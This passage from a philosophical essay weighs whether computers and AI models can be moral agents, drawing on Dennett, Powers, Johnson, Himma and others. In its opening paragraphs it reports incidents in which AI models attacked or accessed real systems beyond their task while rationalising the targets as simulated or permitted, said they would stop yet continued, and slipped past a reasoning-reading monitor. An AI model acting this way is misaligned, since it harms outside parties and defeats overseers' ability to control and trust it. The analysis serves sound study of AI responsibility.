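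Anthropic also reran parts of the incident with altered evidence. When stronger signs of a real internet appeared just before the model committed to uploading the software, the share of reruns in which it said its target might be real rose from about 11 per cent to 88 per cent. Yet it still acted outside the test about 45 per cent of the time, much as before. When a message stated outright that the system was live on the public internet, the model never continued with its original plan, although in 22 per cent of reruns it looked for a simulated way to carry it out.

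These results let us compare ascriptions as Dennett recommends. If Mythos 5 had sincerely believed in the simulation and wanted to avoid real harm, the stronger signs should have made it more cautious. If it had known that the internet was real and didn't care, the outright statement should have made no difference. A better explanation is that it suspected the truth but would stop only if it was certain. That would be recklessness, which means knowingly risking harm. If it had no such suspicion, its failure to check would be closer to negligence, which also counts as a guilty mind on the definition Dennett quotes.

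A simpler rule, that the model tends to continue whatever it has been doing, predicts some of the behaviour better than any of these beliefs. For example, when Anthropic inserted a reminder to attack only the systems named in the task, the model stopped in 90 per cent of reruns if the reminder came immediately before its next action, but in only 40 per cent if three more turns came in between. The rule doesn't explain why the outright statement stopped the original plan, so we still have some reason to ascribe beliefs.

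Opus 4.7 needs a different explanation, because the belief that best predicts its behaviour is that it had permission. When Anthropic asked it about its target at various points in the attack, 89 per cent of the time it said that the company was real, and 75 per cent of the time it said that it had permission. When given further evidence that the company was real, it still went on to access the company's system in 67 per cent of reruns, compared with 69 per cent without that evidence. A notice prohibiting access cut this to 23 per cent, and in most of those cases the model only read information.

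Knowing this would help someone prevent another attack, even if they didn't want to blame the model. Floridi and Sanders consider intentions only when they ask about responsibility, which seems too late here. They could reply that we can record how the model responds to different notices without mentioning its beliefs.

Floridi and Sanders have better support for their distrust of claims about mental states. Anthropic tested an AI monitor that reads records of a model's work and flags dangerous behaviour. The monitor flagged only about 1 per cent of Mythos 5's actions when the records included the model's reasoning, which led it to classify everything as simulated, and about 50 per cent when Anthropic removed the reasoning. But the same monitor would probably have missed the research model's attack if that model had not written about the harm it was causing.

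The research model also shows some signs of the higher-order intentionality that Deep Blue lacked. When Anthropic asked whether it had weighed the evidence about the internet unfairly, it admitted at least some bias every time, and in 28 per cent of its answers it changed its mind and concluded that the internet was real. However, the question itself strongly suggested that the model had been biased. When asked whether it would continue if its target were certainly real, the model said no in 225 of 300 answers, but in 210 of those it carried on with the task anyway, usually after arguing that the target was simulated. Dennett's account requires a system that can use beliefs about its own thinking to correct what it does, and here those beliefs had little effect on the model's behaviour.

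Even if the models met Dennett's conditions for responsibility, they might have an excuse. He thinks that training diminishes responsibility if it leaves an agent unable to respond to evidence. Anthropic trains its models on many simulations, and suspects that this may have made them too ready to conclude that they are in one. It also omitted some exercises that reward a model for accepting failure from Mythos 5's training, and now considers this a mistake. Dennett suggests that we might blame HAL's trainers for not telling it that disconnection was reversible, and the same reasoning would shift some of the blame for these incidents to Anthropic.

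Anthropic also looked for beliefs inside Mythos 5, using a tool that describes a model's internal activity in words. For 44 of the 234 actions where the model described its surroundings as simulated in its reasoning, the tool's descriptions indicated that the surroundings were real. Anthropic considers this weak evidence because the tool can produce unfounded descriptions. On Dennett's account, the descriptions would be evidence of the model's beliefs only if they helped predict its actions. Anthropic's researchers sometimes disagreed about what it means for a model to hold a belief.

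## Whether a moral agent needs intentional states of its own

In *On the Moral Agency of Computers* (2013), the philosopher Thomas Powers defines a moral agent as something that acts for its own reasons and thereby harms or benefits somebody whose harm matters morally. These reasons are intentional states such as beliefs, desires and plans. By this definition, Mythos 5 would be a moral agent only if it had beliefs and desires of its own and these caused the attack. Anthropic's researchers could still work on preventing another break-in while disagreeing about what the model believed.

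Powers therefore rejects Dennett's pragmatic grounds for ascribing beliefs, as well as Floridi and Sanders's claim that a moral agent needs no intentional states. But he agrees with Floridi and Sanders that a moral agent needn't be conscious, and he expects that some computers will eventually qualify. If human beings are wholly material, he sees nothing in them that a computer couldn't have. He also thinks a computer could be a moral agent even if nothing we did to it mattered morally, a possibility that Floridi and Sanders dismiss as unrealistic.

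Powers gives the example of a computer that kills a man called Jones. It contains representations that Jones is standing in a certain place, that he is to be killed, and that it should now use lethal force. Powers is tempted to call the computer a moral agent if these representations cause the killing, but not if an electrical surge causes it.

Floridi and Sanders's criteria can miss this difference. At a level of abstraction that includes the weapon but not the power supply, a power surge looks like the computer changing state without input, which is what they mean by autonomy. They could include the power supply too, but we would think to do so only because we already cared what caused the shot.

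Dennett can usually explain, without looking for inner causes, how a computer firing a weapon differs from a surge firing it. Nobody could predict the surge from the computer's beliefs and desires, so we would return to the physical stance. The case is harder if the surge fires the weapon just before the computer would have. The intentional prediction that Jones will be shot then comes true, although the computer's desire didn't cause the shot. Dennett would have to look beyond this one event and ask, for example, whether the weapon would still have fired if somebody had cancelled the order.

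### Internal and external states

Powers distinguishes internal intentional states from external ones. External states include spoken sentences, maps and designed objects. A shovel's handle is about something in this sense because its designer had to take the human hand into account. A warning on a computer screen is also external, since people gave the words their meaning. Internal states belong to the computer itself. They emerge from its hardware and software without being identical to them, much as Powers thinks a person's reasons emerge from the brain.

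It is hard to tell in practice which states are internal. We can't judge by their origin. Powers compares a computer's programming to a child's genes and upbringing, which also come from outside, and the child still ends up with reasons of its own.

We might ask instead whether a state means anything to the computer. Powers answers that we have no evidence that it doesn't, and that we know other people's reasons only from what they say and do. This is a fair reply to anyone who demands better evidence for computers than for people. But we also have no evidence that a thermostat's reading means nothing to the thermostat, so the reply doesn't help us exclude thermostats.

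The requirement that the states cause the action is more promising, because we can test it. Suppose the email filter stores a number for each sender. If raising the hospital's number sends its next letter to the junk folder, the number is a cause of the sorting. But the number might amount to a belief that the letter is junk, or to a belief that the owner would throw it away. To decide, we could test which belief better predicts what the filter does with advertisements that the owner likes to keep. We would also have chosen to record the stored numbers rather than the circuit voltages. Applying the distinction therefore requires both a choice of observables and something very like the intentional stance.

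Powers's own arguments support the same conclusion. He says that reasons belong to a different level of explanation from circuits or neurons, so a brain scan of somebody behaving strangely would not show their reasons. He also cites the computer scientist Herbert Simon, who thought a chess program's moves demonstrate that it intends to win. Dennett relies on the same evidence. They still disagree over whether successful prediction is only evidence of a belief or all there is to having one. Powers can still say that internal states exist whether or not anybody takes a stance, just as a room has a temperature without a thermometer.

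Research on the inner workings of language models might provide the missing way to detect intentional states. *Artificial Persons* (2026) mentions a framework by Herrmann and Levinstein that connects such research to attributing beliefs and desires, leaving consciousness aside. But this would mean looking for reasons among a machine's physical or computational states, which Powers considers a mistake. The evidence is also still limited. For instance, Arghal and colleagues decoded a map from a model's internal activity but could not establish that the map caused the model's moves.

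### Freedom and consciousness

Johnson (2006), in *Computer systems*, starts from an account of action developed with Powers but reaches the opposite conclusion. When a computer sends a signal that turns off a life-support machine, its internal states cause an outward effect that harms somebody. But the standard account of action also requires those states to be mental, and Johnson denies that a computer's are. Johnson adds that even if some of its states counted as mental, the computer would lack an "intending to act", which can come only from freedom.

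Johnson illustrates this with two men, John and Jack, who have the same beliefs and desires about a woman called Mary. Both want to stop her from doing something terrible, and both see a gun. John shoots her and Jack does not, because only John forms the intention to act.

Dennett would probably doubt that the men's desires were the same. If Jack had a stronger desire not to kill, that would explain the difference, and we might have predicted it. If nothing about either man explains it, "freedom" seems to be only a name for what we can't explain. Johnson concedes that this aspect of human behaviour is somewhat mysterious, but thinks morality makes no sense without it.

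Some computers are not fully deterministic either. Johnson replies that we cannot know whether they are undetermined in the way that matters morally. This uncertainty is a reason to withhold judgment, but it doesn't support Johnson's much stronger conclusion that computers can never be independent moral agents.

Himma argues in *Artificial Agency, Consciousness, and the Criteria for Moral Agency* that a computer could be a moral agent only if it could be conscious. On this account, a moral agent must choose its acts freely, unlike someone whom an injected drug has made helplessly angry. It must also know right from wrong, which means having moral concepts, grasping basic principles, seeing which facts make a principle relevant, and applying it correctly in clear cases. Himma argues that both capacities presuppose consciousness, and that it is irrational to praise or punish anything that can't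 feel pride or shame.

Powers argues that intentional states don't require consciousness, because a book contains them and isn't conscious. But a book's states are external by his own definition, so the example doesn't show that a computer could have internal ones without being conscious.

Semler (2025) gives a fuller reply. According to *Moral Agency Without Consciousness*, a summary of the article by the research group MINT, Semler thinks a non-conscious system could have four capacities: action, possession of moral concepts, responsiveness to moral reasons, and moral understanding. These cover much of what Himma means by knowing right from wrong. *Meta-ethics and AI* (2026) adds an analogy, though not as proof, with the Go program AlphaGo, which plays well without understanding the game as people do. Neither argument explains why it would make sense to punish something that feels nothing.

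A machine's lack of feelings isn't a problem for Floridi and Sanders, because deleting a harmful program stops the harm whether or not the program feels anything. Their dispute with Himma is largely about whether "moral agent" should mean a source of good or evil, or something that must answer for what it does. The lack of feelings matters more for Dennett because he thinks a machine like HAL could really be guilty, but he can repeat his point that we don't acquit cold-blooded murderers for feeling no shame.

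The table shows which premise of each account each of these three philosophers rejects. The entries for Johnson and Himma in the last column are inferences from their conditions for moral agency.

| Philosopher | Could a computer be a moral agent? | Premise of Floridi and Sanders that this rejects | Premise of Dennett that this rejects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Powers | Yes, if its own intentional states cause its actions | Moral agency does not require intentional states | Predictive success is enough for having beliefs |
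| Johnson | No, because it lacks mental states and freedom | We may judge moral agency at a level that leaves out designers and users | Ascribing beliefs to a machine can be more than a metaphor |
| Himma | Only if it could be conscious | Moral agency is separable from responsibility | A guilty mind need not feel anything |

### Keeping designers in view

Johnson objects to leaving out designers and users, and argues from the example of a landmine. Years after a war, a child steps on the mine and it explodes. Nobody controls the mine by then, but Johnson denies that it acts on its own, because its designers made it respond to pressure and soldiers chose where to put it. Johnson says the same of a program that searches the internet for vulnerable computers, infects them, and learns from each attempt. Its designer and user may no longer know exactly how it works, but it learns only as somebody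 programmed it to learn. In Johnson's view, the program, its designer and its user act together, and the designer and user are taking a risk with consequences they can't foresee.

Johnson still calls computers "moral entities" because how people design them makes a moral difference. Calling them independent moral agents risks leading people to see technology as beyond human control and to stop demanding better designs.

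Floridi and Sanders could reply that we sometimes need a level of abstraction that covers only the program. If the program goes on infecting computers after its author's arrest, knowing the author's intentions won't stop it. Johnson also allows us to examine the designer, the program or the user separately. But the reply shows only that we should study the program, which we could do without calling it a moral agent.

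In *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents*, Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf use Floridi and Sanders's levels of abstraction to ask whether a system could change its own programming so much that its designer was no longer responsible for it. They argue that the designer keeps strong moral responsibility even if the system's table of instructions is fully modifiable and the system meets Floridi and Sanders's conditions for moral agency.

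Floridi and Sanders can accept this, since a program's accountability need not cancel its designer's responsibility. Powers's comparison with children is a bigger challenge, because we don't hold parents responsible for everything their adult children do. But parents don't write the rules by which a child learns, while a designer chooses both the original table and how it can change. Even so, if nobody could have foreseen a particular change, the designer seems responsible mainly for taking the risk.

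Aboumohammadi Ardakan and Zakeri (2026), in *A Study and Evaluation of the Mindless Morality Theory*, also object to the use of levels. They cite Johnson and Miller's 2008 argument that morality already has its own level of abstraction, with its own concepts, so we can't enlarge the class of moral agents just by moving to another level. They add that describing a driverless car as a decision-maker doesn't give it a mind. In their view, Floridi wrongly infers "this really is a moral agent" from "this is a moral agent at some level".

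Floridi and Sanders don't need that inference, because they recognise no fact about agency independent of a level of abstraction. The 2008 argument is harder for them to answer. They have to explain why a level without intentions is suitable for moral questions, and their best explanation is that it helps us find and stop sources of harm. That is one moral purpose, but someone deciding whether to forgive a harm has a different one, and usually needs to know whether the harm was intended.

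Aboumohammadi Ardakan and Zakeri also criticise the argument that we should leave out mental states because we can't observe them directly. We can't feel other people's pain either, but it matters a great deal to our moral judgments. This is a good objection, since a condition can be necessary even if it is hard to check. Floridi and Sanders can reply that a practical test has to use what we can check, but Dennett's method suggests that we can check for beliefs and desires too, at least indirectly.

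A defender of Floridi might answer that requiring a mind is just prejudice in favour of human beings. Aboumohammadi Ardakan and Zakeri reject this defence because they derive the requirement from the difference between action and mere behaviour. They accept that a lending algorithm that removes racial discrimination has a moral role, but deny that this makes it a moral agent.

### Going by appearances

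Coeckelbergh (2009), in *Virtual moral agency, virtual moral responsibility*, draws a different conclusion from the difficulty of knowing other minds. In everyday life we hold people responsible because of how they appear to us, and even a court considering a murderer's state of mind has only outward evidence of it. If a robot appeared to have the capacities of a moral agent, we should therefore ascribe "virtual" agency and responsibility to it, whatever was going on inside it, and any blame or punishment should also be virtual. Coeckelbergh thought that no robot of the time met this condition, and that we should meanwhile blame users and designers.

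Legal practice gives this view some support. In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay (2026) argue that legal intent has never simply described a person's inner states, and that the law routinely infers it, imputes it or even treats it as a useful fiction. But courts also correct their inferences. If a defendant's tearful account turns out to be a performance, the verdict may change, however convincing it was. Coeckelbergh could call the new evidence just another appearance, but would then have to explain why it should outweigh the first.

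Appearances are also easy to manufacture. Coeckelbergh points out that designers can give a machine whatever "mask" they like, so a company could shift blame by selling a program that apologises movingly for its mistakes. Dennett's test is harder to pass this way, because the apology would be evidence of regret only if ascribing regret helped us predict what the program did next time.

Coeckelbergh makes two objections to Floridi and Sanders. He argues first that their approach is not as free of a human viewpoint as they suppose, because "system" is itself a human concept. But a concept invented by people can apply equally well to nonhuman things, just as the metre can measure both trees and people. He also argues that they assume full access to reality but describe it in terms of system states instead of mental states. This misreads them, since they deny that any model reveals a system's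 intrinsic nature.

### The AI-stance

In *The AI-Stance*, Strasser and Wilby (2023) propose a new stance for machines that people interact with socially. They consider these machines more than tools but less than full agents, and think the design stance understates their intelligence while the intentional stance overstates it. They also worry that taking the intentional stance implies moral responsibility, though they acknowledge that Dennett reserves a separate "personal stance" for treating something as an ethical being.

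From the AI-stance, we treat the machine as fully rational in choosing means but assume it can't evaluate or reconsider its ends. For example, a courier following a program's directions may leave the choice of route entirely to the program, but has to decide whether arriving quickly is worth driving dangerously. Strasser and Wilby would divide moral responsibility between the two within this limited task. They suggest the human share might be smaller if the machine acts too quickly or unpredictably for a person to intervene.

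Dennett could reply that the intentional stance already allows for this. Somebody playing a chess computer ascribes a desire to win to it without supposing that it could decide to value something else. Strasser and Wilby quote Dennett's remark that IBM's quiz-playing computer Watson lacked "self-generated ends", and would become a colleague only if it could fully take part in giving and evaluating reasons. Their proposal looks like the intentional stance, but restricts which desires we ascribe. Floridi and Sanders could record the same restriction as an observable by noting whether a machine's goals ever change.

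Strasser and Wilby say that the intentional stance does not apply outside the domain a machine was designed for. That holds for a chess computer, but part of the restriction is now out of date, because Smolin and Wilder could predict language models' decisions in one area with a formula fitted to two others.

It is less clear whether language models can reconsider their ends. The model that made detours to collect a useless key was pursuing something nobody had asked for, but this doesn't show that it weighed one end against another. A better test would be to give a model a goal, let it discover a good reason to abandon it, and see whether its actions change as well as its words. Anthropic came close to this test when it questioned its research model, and the model's stated willingness to stop rarely changed what it did.
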